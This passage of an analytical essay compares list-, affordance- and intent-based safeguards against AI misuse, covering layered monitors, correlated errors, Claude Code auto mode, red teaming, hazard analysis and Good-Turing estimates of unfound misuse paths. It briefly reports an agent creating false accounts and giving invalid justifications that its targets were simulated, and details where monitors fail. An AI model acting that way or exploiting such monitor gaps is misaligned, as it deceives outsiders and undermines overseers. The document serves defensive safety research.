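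Pramod and colleagues write that the set of harmful intents is "unknowable in advance", so any written policy for a monitor will be incomplete. Intent-based safeguards therefore have gaps, as lists of dangerous domains do, but probably fewer, because a rule against helping someone injure people covers trucks, motorcycles and tools that nobody has invented yet. As with the Convention, much of the difficulty is in recognising the purpose in a particular case.

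### Verified access

A monitor can judge a series of requests only if it can identify which ones belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider cannot reliably distinguish pooled misuse from ordinary use if it cannot link requests to a person.

One response is verified access, in which a developer checks who someone is and what work they do, then relaxes some restrictions for them. Anthropic's tiers for security professionals and OpenAI's access for trusted people are examples.

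Verifying a user's identity or job gives the developer evidence that the user has a legitimate role. It also links requests to someone who could lose access or be prosecuted for misusing the model. Verification is more informative than a stated purpose because faking an identity or job takes more effort than lying about a purpose.

Still, a person's role doesn't prove what each request is for. A security professional can turn against an employer, and a thief can take over a verified account. Arms control has a similar problem with declared purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a certificate for exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to countries outside the treaty, stating that nobody will use them for prohibited purposes. UNIDIR noted that the treaty provided no international monitoring of these certificates, so their value depended on how carefully each government checked them.

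Verified access also suits some subjects much better than others. Security testing is a recognised profession, and its members have a clear reason to ask for things most people don't need. But a student or hobbyist in the field may have no employer to vouch for them. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger identity checks reduce access and privacy.

Someone who rents a truck to move house has no professional qualification to show the rental company. Rental companies ordinarily check a customer's driving licence and payment card, but attackers have rented trucks anyway. The licence shows that the customer may drive, and the company's records help the police after an attack, but neither shows what the customer intends to do.

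### Lies, false suspicion and privacy

The most obvious objection to intent-based safeguards is that people lie. The Convention's test of type and quantity suggests a partial answer, comparing the declared purpose with the actions the user requests. Someone who says he is inviting friends to a wedding has no need to email 10,000 strangers. This comparison would expose some lies, but not the truck renter's, because someone moving house would need a truck.

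Innocent people can also look suspicious. A crime novelist may ask questions that sound worse than an attacker's, and a safety officer preparing for a parade has to think about how someone might attack it. A follow-up question or a short delay would inconvenience them less than a refusal, but a mild response may not stop anyone, as with the airport prescreening flags in 2001.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy even when the monitor makes no mistakes. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism and warn against treating their scores as proof that monitors are ready to control real traffic. A monitor that reads everything a user asks an agent to do will collect information about illnesses, debts and family quarrels. Users who know this may avoid asking for help with these problems.

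A developer can reduce the intrusion by having software screen the transcripts and showing staff only those it flags. How much this helps depends on the false-positive rate. At the benchmark's limit of 10%, staff could read one in ten harmless sessions. Reducing false positives would therefore protect privacy as well as save work.

### Harm without a malicious user

An intent-based safeguard can also fail because the user forms a harmful purpose only after the check. Someone might rent a truck to move house and decide a day later to attack people with it. Even a monitor that detected intent perfectly would have approved the booking.

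In other cases the user means no harm. The owner of a hijacked email agent is a victim, and blocking their account for malicious intent would punish the wrong person. Agents can also cause damage while following harmless instructions, as happened in earlier tests on everyday computer tasks. In these cases a monitor has to watch the agent. The Oxford results for hijacked agents suggest that this can work well when the harmful action is recognisable.

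### Safe-completions

OpenAI has reduced its reliance on judging the user. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the models in ChatGPT traditionally learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the user's intent. This worked well for openly malicious prompts but was unreliable when the intent was unclear. It was especially unsuitable for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe but a detailed one could help an attacker.

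OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about igniting a firework display. The user might be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing a school project or building explosives. If the model can only answer in full or refuse, answering would help the user who is building explosives, and refusing would fail the other two.

The company introduced a different method, safe-completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within OpenAI's safety policy:

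maximise helpfulness(answer), subject to the answer meeting the safety policy

With this approach, the model can explain a subject in general terms and leave out details that someone could use to cause harm, without having to decide which of the three people is asking. The pupil still gets an answer, though it may be less detailed than he wanted.

In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI compared the model with o3, an earlier one trained to refuse. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer, especially on dual-use prompts, that its failures were less severe, and that its answers were substantially more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI reported the same pattern in controlled experiments, which makes it more likely that the training method was responsible.

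Safe-completions are largely an affordance-based safeguard, because they restrict answers based on what those answers would enable. They depend on a policy that can identify dangerous answers, and such a policy is unlikely to flag a delivery schedule or a list of rental companies. A rule based only on the output would also ignore evidence of the user's intent. If one user asks an agent to book a truck and another asks for the same truck after writing that he wants to drive into a crowd, the bookings are identical, but the agent should clearly refuse the second user.

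Actions are also harder than answers to make partly safe. A model can explain fireworks in less detail, but an agent asked to book a truck can't limit its help in the same way. It could fill in the reservation and leave the user to pay, but that would delay an attacker by only about a minute.

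## Lists, affordances and intent applied to the same cases

The truck booking gets past all three approaches, but it is a single, hard case. The table below applies each approach to six other cases, assuming it is the operator's only safeguard. The list resembles the developers' own lists, so it includes biological weapons and hacking but not fertilizer. The affordance rule holds back actions that could seriously or irreversibly affect outsiders, and details in an answer that would let a reader cause such effects. The intent rule uses the user's account and everything the user has written in the session. Each cell gives the evidence, the decision and the most likely error.

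| Case | List | Affordance rule | Intent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a listed pathogen | A listed subject. Refuse detailed help. Turns away biologists. | What the answer would enable. Answer in general terms. Misjudges which details matter. | The user's history and job. Help a vetted biologist. Trusts a liar or a stolen account. |
| Farmer buys fertilizer | Nothing listed. Allow. No error. | An ordinary purchase. Allow. No error. | A farm's account and past orders. Allow. Suspects a new farmer with no history. |
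| Attacker buys fertilizer | Nothing listed. Allow. Misses the attack. | An ordinary purchase. Allow. Misses the attack. | The order and anything else he wrote. Refuse if he revealed his purpose. Misses him if he didn't. |
| Novelist asks how a fictional attack might unfold | Violence in the text. Refuse, if the list has such a category. Blocks fiction. | How well the scene would work as a plan. Write it without working details. Leaves in something useful. | A manuscript or a claim to be writing one. Help. Trusts an attacker who claims to write novels. |
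| Agent has private files and outgoing mail | Two permitted tools. Allow both. Misses a leak. | Private data could reach outsiders. Require approval. Delays routine emails. | A harmless user. Allow. Misses an outsider who hijacks the agent. |
| Agent creates false accounts for a harmless user | No listed subject until it attempts hacking. Allow the accounts. Misses the deception. | The accounts deceive outsiders. Block them. Blocks legitimate test accounts. | A harmless user. Allow. Misses the agent's own conduct. |

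The farmer and the attacker place identical orders. Adding fertilizer to the list would stop both of them.

In the last two rows, the operator could apply the intent rule to the agent instead of the user. That would help, but an agent's explanation of its own conduct is unreliable evidence. In replays of the UK AI Security Institute's incident, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. They warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder.

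### Where each approach works best

Lists work best where the harm would be extreme and few people have an innocent reason to ask, as with the pathogen. Affordance rules work best where the agent itself acts, because an operator can check the effect of emailing a contract without knowing why the agent is doing it. Intent rules need a known user and plenty of context, so they can work for a farm that has ordered fertilizer every spring for years but not for the first message from a new account.

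Hacking could also do extreme harm, but a list alone serves defenders badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much checking users' identity can change what a model does for them. With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates that a security flaw is real. With the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, it completed 92%. These figures don't measure how many attackers get through the vetting.

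The attacker's fertilizer order is an exception to the pattern. The agent itself acts, so the affordance rule should do best, but it allows the order because the purchase harms nobody. Affordance rules therefore work when the agent's own action does the damage, but not when the agent supplies an ordinary item that a person later misuses.

### A layering calculation

Since the three approaches make different errors, an operator might combine them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company handles 10 million sessions a day and 10 of them are malicious. An affordance gate picks out the 1% of sessions in which the agent does something consequential and sends them to an intent review. The review catches 99% of the malicious sessions it receives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

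- sessions reviewed: 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000
- false alarms: 100,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Reviewing every session would produce about 10,000 false alarms, as in the earlier single-filter example, so the gate cuts false alarms by 99%. But suppose that 4 of the 10 malicious users want only advice, such as a plan to carry out themselves. The agent does nothing consequential in those sessions, so the gate never passes them to the review. The review catches about 5.9 of the other six (6 × 0.99).

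The company could find some of these users by also sending sessions on listed subjects to the review. Suppose this adds 10,000 sessions, including those of two of the four advice-seekers.

| Arrangement | Malicious sessions caught | False alarms | Malicious share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent review of everything | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Affordance gate, then review | 5.9 | about 100 | 1 in 18 |
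| Affordance gate or list, then review | 7.9 | about 110 | 1 in 15 |

In this example, adding the list catches two more attackers and raises only about ten more false alarms. The two attackers whom nobody reviews are asking for advice about ordinary things, so the layered system still misses part of the problem that lists could not cover. The figure of 5.9 is an optimistic estimate, because it assumes that all six of the other attackers have the agent do something the gate treats as consequential. A truck booking has mild direct effects and might not qualify.

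Anthropic used a gate of about this size when it searched for attacks on outsiders. A scan for signs of internet access passed about 1.9% of the transcripts to Claude. That search took place after the agents had acted, but a live safeguard has to decide before they act.

### When layers make the same mistakes

The calculation also assumes that the review judges each session afresh. In practice it may repeat the gate's mistakes. *Agentic Security* describes this with a number, ρ, for how often a later check simply copies an earlier one on the cases the earlier one got wrong. *Agentic Security* (2026) is about AI tools that test computer security, but the same idea applies here:

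false alarms ≈ 100,000 × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.001)

| How often the review copies the gate's mistakes (ρ) | False alarms per day |
|---|---|
| Never | about 100 |
| 1% | about 1,100 |
| 10% | about 10,100 |
| Always | about 100,000 |

At 10%, the company has as many false alarms as it would with no gate but still catches only 5.9 of the 10 attackers. This could happen if the review treats a large effect as a sign of bad intent. An event organiser who emails 10,000 guests would trigger the gate because of the number of messages, and the review might then flag her for the same reason.

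Layers can also miss the same attacks. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, harm occurs once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, it occurs in 10% of cases, and nine of the safeguards add no protection. The paper is about methods of training safe AI, but the same arithmetic applies to misuse filters.

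Language models often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared a cheap classifier with several language models that graded the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts. On the classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Passing the classifier's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. The study counted disagreements with human graders as errors, though the graders can be wrong themselves, and none of the tasks involved spotting attackers. Still, the result suggests that a second AI judge may miss many of the first one's mistakes.

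Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, so buying the layers from different companies should help somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that a consistent shared error leaves no contradiction to detect, so an operator can't rely on disagreements between layers to find their mistakes.

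Layers have a better chance of catching each other's misses when they use different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined a classifier of a conversation's text with a probe of the model's internal activity while it writes. Their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, and combining them improved protection more. Similarly, an affordance gate that uses only actions and an intent review that uses the user's words should complement each other, as long as the review doesn't just grade the actions again.

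### Layers in deployed systems

Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tried their system on a month of live traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the text classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Outsiders then spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness. This is strong evidence that layers can enforce a list with few refusals. But both layers look for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material, so they improve enforcement without widening coverage, and neither would flag the fertilizer order.

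Auto mode in Claude Code is a closer match to an affordance gate with an intent check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude can read files, and edit files inside the user's project, without a check. For most other actions, a model assesses the action's actual effect and whether the user authorised it. The model first applies a fast filter, with instructions to err towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action the filter flags.

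| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then careful review | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful review cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the unauthorised actions that the filter had caught. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30%. The same model often changed its verdict once it had room to reason. The resulting fall in false alarms suggests that *Agentic Security* goes too far when it dismisses two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency".

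Anthropic also tried a version that was given the agent's actions but not the user's messages, which is close to a pure affordance rule. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The full system missed more dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

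These errors count against the idea that intent rules work well when the context is rich and the user is known. The 52 cases came from Anthropic employees, and the model could read everything they had typed in the session. Knowing who a user is evidently isn't enough to determine what they have agreed to. Auto mode also does more to protect users from their agents than to protect the public from malicious users, who would authorise the harm themselves. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", which are actions, such as sending secrets outside, that auto mode should refuse even if the user asks for them. These are affordance rules that take priority over the intent check.

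How an operator assigns actions to layers can matter as much as how many layers there are. In a small test for *Parallax* (2026), a classifier and a second evaluator together blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. The classifier caused 14 of these errors because it had been trained on malicious text rather than the actions of agents. When the system sent the types of action the classifier tended to misjudge straight to the evaluator, which considers context, it blocked none of the 50, though a sample that small can't rule out a false-positive rate of several percent.

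OpenAI combines all three approaches for biology. A fast classifier detects the subject, a slower model judges whether the answer is dangerous, and staff or software can restrict accounts that show signs of malicious intent. OpenAI trains the main model's refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested a safeguarded version of Astra, found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Even in biology, which suits lists unusually well, better protection came with more refusals of harmless requests. The combined figures don't show which layer was responsible.

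### Whether the defence belongs outside the model

These layers, however arranged, would not distinguish the farmer from an attacker who says nothing about his plans. A seller might, because it may know whether the customer has a farm, where the goods are going and what he has bought before. One could therefore argue that much of the defence belongs with sellers, online platforms and the police. Sellers can also stop attackers who have never used AI. Police can compare reports from several shops and get a warrant, whereas an AI company can do little more than close an account and report it.

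Outsiders helped in the UK AI Security Institute's incident. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and the institute says a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. The institute then worked with GitHub, where the agent had created its accounts, to remove what the agent had left behind.

One objection is that agents act too fast for this. EU law gives sellers 24 hours to report a suspicious purchase, and in that time an agent sending one message a second could contact 86,400 people. At the institute, nobody noticed the agent's behaviour for three days.

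People who check each step also often approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent and reviewed its commands, including one that was clearly dangerous. Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and those who had answered 50 or more requests refused it only about 5% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

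Keeping a person as an extra check would have added very little protection. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of those. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and the testers may have been less careful with an unfamiliar project than owners would be with their own. A bored tester's performance is also a poor guide to how well a detective or an experienced seller would do.

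The argument from speed is strongest for digital harm. An agent can leak a contract in seconds, but sellers of fertilizer or trucks often have days to ask questions about an order. Safeguards outside the model can also be fast. A platform can automatically limit how many accounts one user opens, and an operator can cut off internet access that an agent doesn't need. After the incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Safeguards inside the AI company may still act too late. OpenAI's monitor for misaligned behaviour runs alongside the agent, and the company acknowledges that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

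Sellers and police are limited in a different way, because they can't see the conversation. If a chatbot helps someone plan an attack and he then buys what he needs in a shop, the AI company has evidence of the plan and the shop has evidence of the purchase, but neither may look alarming by itself. Connecting the two would require companies to share information about their customers, most of whom would be innocent. In the invented example, even with the affordance gate, a company that reported every flagged session to the police would report about 17 innocent people for each attacker.

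## Testing for misuse that nobody has listed

A developer with several safeguards still needs to know what gets past them. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases that produces a score. Its makers generally draw up categories of harm and write cases for each, so the score mostly reflects harms that somebody has already listed.

### What benchmark scores leave out

Li and colleagues catalogued 40 benchmarks that test how safely agents behave, and compared them with ten categories of risk, such as direct misuse, prompt injection and privacy. Together, the benchmarks cover a broad range of risks, but Li and colleagues found that the number of categories a benchmark covers often overstates how thoroughly it tests them.

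They also ran twelve models on four benchmarks, together covering three of the ten categories, and checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Their measure, Kendall's W, is 1 if all the rankings match. Four random rankings would score 0.25 on average, and these four scored 0.10. With so few benchmarks, the test could have missed a real but modest agreement. Still, if a model's rank on one listed harm predicts its rank on another so poorly, we have little reason to expect it to predict anything about unlisted harms.

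*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that comes closest to testing for improvised harm, has the same limitation. It contains 2,653 cases in which every step looks legitimate but the whole sequence does harm. The most vulnerable combination of model and agent software tested did the harmful thing in 82.9% of cases, and the least vulnerable in 20.4%. But every case belongs to one of ten categories, including stealing data, destroying files and gaining unauthorised privileges. Feng and colleagues took these categories from public databases of software vulnerabilities and earlier research, and added some of their own. An agent could therefore pass every case and still help with harm outside the ten categories, such as by booking a truck for an attacker.

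A broader taxonomy is only a partial solution. *ATBench* (2026) combines 8 sources of risk, 14 ways for an agent to fail and 10 kinds of harm, which allows 1,120 combinations. Physical harm is one of the ten, so a truck attack would fit, but the test will include one only if the model that generates the cases produces it.

Some harmful actions fit none of the usual categories. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes emails without permission, which breaks the rules for agents but may not count as harmful content or a cyberattack. A single overall score can also hide a weak category. In one set of tests in *Poly-Guard* (2025), guard models had an average F1 score of 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is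 1.

### Red teams from many trades

Finding unlisted misuse requires a search, most commonly red teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make a system do harm. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes an "almost endless universe" of possible malicious uses and suggests five ways to choose which ones to study: ask experts, look at past incidents, work through existing taxonomies, consider what worries policymakers, and model the threats to high-risk systems. Three of the five start from something people have already noticed. Goldstein and Sastry accept that any risk assessment is limited by the threats its authors can think of.

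An open-ended red team tries to loosen that limit by working without a list of subjects. The organiser gives each tester an agent with ordinary permissions in a sealed environment, names a broad kind of harm, and asks for any path to it. Testers work alone at first, because groups that talk first tend to settle on the first good idea. They record each path step by step, and the organiser pools the results and groups them by mechanism.

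The choice of testers matters more than the instructions they are given. Someone who has spent ten years dispatching lorries knows which checks are actually done and which exist only on paper, and a bookkeeper knows the same about payments. But people who work with an object daily may be more fixed on its normal use than newcomers are, so a good team would include newcomers too. It should also include people who know what agents can do, since a bookkeeper may not realise that an agent could open 500 accounts overnight.

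Who employs the testers also affects what they find. According to Goldstein and Sastry, a company's own staff know its models best but can fall into groupthink. If they believe the company wants to release a product, they also have a reason to play down risks or not to look for new ones. Outside contractors bring wider expertise, but confidentiality agreements may discourage them from speaking up. An independent body, such as a government AI institute, could oversee the work and vet each tester once on behalf of several companies.

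Testers can also use AI models to search for unlisted misuse. Models can generate candidates with little human effort, and judging a candidate is often easier than inventing one. However, a thousand runs of one model may produce only a few distinct ideas, worded differently.

### DARPA's Improv program

In March 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, opened a nationwide search for ways that easily bought products might become security threats. It invited engineers, biologists, programmers and skilled hobbyists to take part. According to DARPA's *Mining Everyday Technologies to Anticipate Possibilities* (2016), the agency had previously relied on small groups of technical experts, but so much powerful technology was now on sale that any such group "only covers a small slice of the available possibilities".

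The program, called Improv, went beyond collecting ideas. Popular Science's *New DARPA Program Wants You To Turn Hoverboards And BB-8s Into Weapons* reported that chosen participants would have 30 days to study whether an idea was feasible and 75 days to build a working prototype, with awards of around $40,000. DARPA also changed its purchasing rules so that people who weren't defence contractors could take part. Building prototypes was a sensible check, because brainstorming often produces alarming ideas that may not work.

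The program's outcome is hard to judge because DARPA does not appear to have published what the participants built, how many ideas worked, or whether any countermeasure followed. DARPA's *Improv*, the program's current page, lists its aims as representative examples of what people could build, plus countermeasures and US capabilities based on them, and marks the program as complete. DARPA's *Improv 2* describes a follow-on, also complete, that looked at small systems made from commercial parts and open-source software. The trade site CBRNE Central reported that one contract under the follow-on was worth $1,486,535.

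The secrecy is understandable, but it prevents outsiders from learning whether hobbyists and people from other fields found threats that DARPA's usual experts had missed, which would be the most useful thing to know about Improv. The program was also narrower than its launch suggested. By October 2016 DARPA described its aim as finding threats to military operations, equipment and personnel. Improv is therefore a good precedent for how to organise a search, but it provides no evidence of how well such a search works.

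### Working backward from the harm

Red teamers usually start with a tool and look for something bad to do with it. An analyst can also start with the bad outcome, ask what would have to be true just before it happened, and repeat the question for each answer until only permissions and ordinary facts remain. Engineers draw the result as a fault tree, which shows whether each event requires all of its conditions or just one.

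An office agent like the one that leaked a contract can give private information to an outsider only if it holds the information and has a way to pass it on. It could hold the information because it can read private files, or because a user pasted the text into a message. It could pass the information on by email. The analyst then asks what else could carry words to an outsider, and may think of a calendar invitation, the route that a benchmark overlooked in Owiredu-Ashley's tests.

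Working backward from severe harms can suggest the rules that a closure calculation needs but cannot produce itself. It also starts from a shorter list, since there are fewer kinds of severe harm than ways to cause them. Finally, it shows which conditions many paths to harm share, and those conditions are good places for a safeguard.

But the analyst still has to think of the calendar invitation. For physical attacks, the tree also tends to end in things everyone has, such as a vehicle, so the analyst finds the path but no practical place to block it.

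### Hazard analysis from engineering

Safety engineers have more systematic ways to find dangers that no accident has yet revealed. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control and doesn't assume that any part has broken. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions of the system that could lead to them.
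2. Draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each instruction or action, work out when it would be unsafe.
4. Find out how each unsafe action could come about.

The third step comes with four prompts, which stop the analyst from looking only for the obvious mistake. In the office, the analyst could apply them to the agent's power to share information:

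| Prompt | What it suggests for the office agent |
|---|---|
| Harm results from the action | The agent shares a contract with an outsider |
| Harm results from the lack of the action | The agent notices a leak and does not tell the manager |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent shares a file before the manager has approved it |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | An outsider can still open the file a year after the project ended |

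A red teamer would probably find the leak in the first row but could easily miss the one in the last. STPA's weakness is in the second step, because the prompts apply only to what is on the diagram. An analyst who draws only the customer, the travel agent and the rental company will not consider the street where the attack takes place. The method also takes skilled people a long time and gives no probabilities, so somebody still has to rank the results.

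ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, addresses dangers that nobody has identified. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a camera misreading the road in low sun. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and must also search for unknown ones, for example through long test drives and randomised simulations, until there is good evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

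Statistics can supply part of that evidence. If a car drives N representative hours without a hazardous surprise, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N per hour. After 30,000 such hours, that upper bound is one surprise per 10,000 hours.

This reasoning works for hazards such as low sun, which occur regardless of where the camera is weak. The 3/N rule would not apply to attackers, who look for weak spots. The standard includes misuse that a developer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver trusting the system too much, but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. An AI developer could still usefully copy the habit of assuming that unknown hazards remain and setting aside time to look for them. The EU's duty to look for further risks also encourages this habit.

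### Removing a category from the training data

All these searches look for new misuse. A developer can also estimate how a safeguard would cope with new misuse by pretending not to know about an old kind. In a held-out category test, the developer removes every example of one category from a classifier's training data, trains it on the rest, and measures how much of the missing category it catches. Repeating this for each category c gives a set of losses:

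loss(c) = catch rate with c in training − catch rate without c

Both rates must be measured at the same false-positive rate. Otherwise a classifier could do well on the missing category just by flagging more of everything.

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, ran a test of this type on a small guard model. They picked four topics at random from a public dataset of prompts, removed all the training examples on those topics, and compared the result with a model trained on everything. The scores are F1 scores out of 100:

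| Topic | In the training data | Removed from it |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| False or misleading information | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the guard learned general signs of unsafe behaviour rather than just memorising each topic's vocabulary. The first three rows support this conclusion and suggest that a list can help catch misuse it does not name.

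But the training data still included topics similar to most of the missing ones. It kept a separate topic on misinformation that causes material harm when false information was removed, and it kept hate speech and cyberattacks when violence and fraud were removed. Copyright had no similar topic, and that is where the guard's score dropped. Islam and Surdeanu call the score of 62.2 reasonable for an unseen topic. If the copyright cases were all unsafe prompts, as their description of the dataset suggests, that score means the guard caught about 45% of them, compared with 77% when it had seen the topic. The dataset also consists of prompts, most of which presumably reveal something harmful in their wording, unlike a truck booking.

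Similarity also mattered in a test on agents. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained language models to recognise conversations in which a user wanted help with hacking. They then asked the models whether agents in other transcripts had done anything dangerous that nobody had requested. Training on hacking produced 75% of the improvement that training on similar agent transcripts did. Hacking, the closest of the other subjects they tried, transferred best.

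Martin and Roger also noticed that a model trained on hacking began to flag chemical weapons and misinformation when it was asked only about cyberattacks. They reasonably count this "overflowing" as a failure, because the model didn't follow its instructions. But it could help catch unlisted harm, provided the model doesn't also flag harmless requests.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports much less encouraging results for probes that use a language model's internal activity to detect harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but they caught between 0 and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar harmful sets. The researchers then replaced the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged most of these prompts, so they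 had evidently learned how harmful requests tend to be worded. The study held out whole datasets rather than categories of harm, but it shows that a safeguard can score very well without recognising harm.

A weaker version of the test uses new categories for familiar kinds of harm. *Shieldstral* (2026) tested a guard model on 90 categories that differ in name and scope from those in its training data but cover similar harms. This can show whether the model memorised its labels, but not how it would handle a kind of harm absent from its training data.

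Safeguards that don't depend on training for each category may do better. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) found that general-purpose language models, when simply asked whether a question was harmful, largely outperformed specialised products. The questions came from 11 known categories, so the result only suggests that these models would also do better on unlisted misuse. By contrast, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a specialised probe for hacking and notes that covering other harms, such as biological weapons, will need suitable data, a clear policy and separate tests for each.

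For improvised harm, holding out mechanisms would be more informative than holding out topics. A developer could remove every training example in which an agent leaks data through a shared calendar, including examples filed under other headings, and then test that route. The result would probably still overestimate performance on unlisted misuse, because developers can only hold out categories that somebody has thought of, and the rest are likely to be stranger.

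Independent groups could make the test harder to game. *BELLS* (2024) proposed that they keep some tests of newly discovered failures private, as a stand-in for problems that safeguard developers did not know existed. It also proposed tests for agents, but progress on these has been slow, and *BELLS-O* (2026), a later benchmark of safeguards, does not cover agents.

### Estimating what the search has missed

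Goldstein and Sastry point out that it is hard to know when a red team has done enough. Statisticians have a simple rule for a similar problem, which Alan Turing devised while breaking German codes in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many of the animals in a forest belong to species they haven't yet recorded.

Suppose that testers independently find n misuse paths, and that f₁ of the mechanisms behind them turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is

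P(the next path uses a new mechanism) ≈ f₁ ÷ n

If 200 independently found paths include 24 whose mechanism appears only once, the estimate is 24 ÷ 200, or 12%.

The reason is easy to see if one imagines that each of the 200 paths in turn was the last to arrive. A path would have been new on arrival only if no other path shared its mechanism, and that is true of 24 of them. In symbols, if mechanism j has probability pⱼ of being behind any given path, the expected number that appear once is

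E(f₁) = n × Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹

Dividing by n gives Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the chance that the nth path uses a mechanism that none of the first n − 1 paths used.

The 12% is uncertain. If another 15 mechanisms appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 5 to 19%. The estimate also applies only to the next path and doesn't count the mechanisms still unfound. A related formula, f₁² ÷ (2f₂), where f₂ is the number of mechanisms that appeared exactly twice, gives a rough lower bound for that count, which is 19 in this example. Neither figure accounts for how much harm the missing mechanisms could do.

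The estimate also depends on what the organiser counts as one mechanism. If the organiser groups email, calendar invitations and shared files together, fewer mechanisms will appear only once and the estimate will fall without any new evidence. The organiser should set the grouping rules before seeing the paths, and ideally have two people apply them separately.

The estimate depends most heavily on testers working independently. If 100 testers submit one path each and 24 mechanisms appear only once, the estimate is 24%. If each tester also has a friend on the team who copies the idea, the organiser has 200 paths, every mechanism appears at least twice, and the estimate is zero. Real testers rarely copy so exactly, but people with the same training think of the same things, and so do copies of the same AI model. If the organiser pays only for new ideas, the estimate will be too high, because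 testers will hold back the common ones.

An organiser can check whether an estimate from one group holds for other people by collecting paths from a second group. Suppose software engineers produce a list of misuse paths, with a Good-Turing estimate that 12% of further submissions would be missing from it. Drivers, nurses and accountants then submit 50 paths. If 20 of those are missing from the engineers' list, the figure for people outside software is nearer 40%.

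Attackers break the estimate altogether, because they don't choose paths the way testers do. Once a developer has blocked the known mechanisms, a determined attacker goes looking for the others. If a share q of attackers look for gaps and always find one, while the rest behave like the testers, the chance that an attacker's path is new becomes

(1 − q) × 0.12 + q

With q at 10% this is about 21%, and with q at 50% it is 56%. The Good-Turing figure is therefore more useful for deciding whether to keep searching than for reassuring the public. A high figure is good evidence that the search should continue, but a low one may mean only that the testers have run out of ideas.

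### Scoring what the testers find

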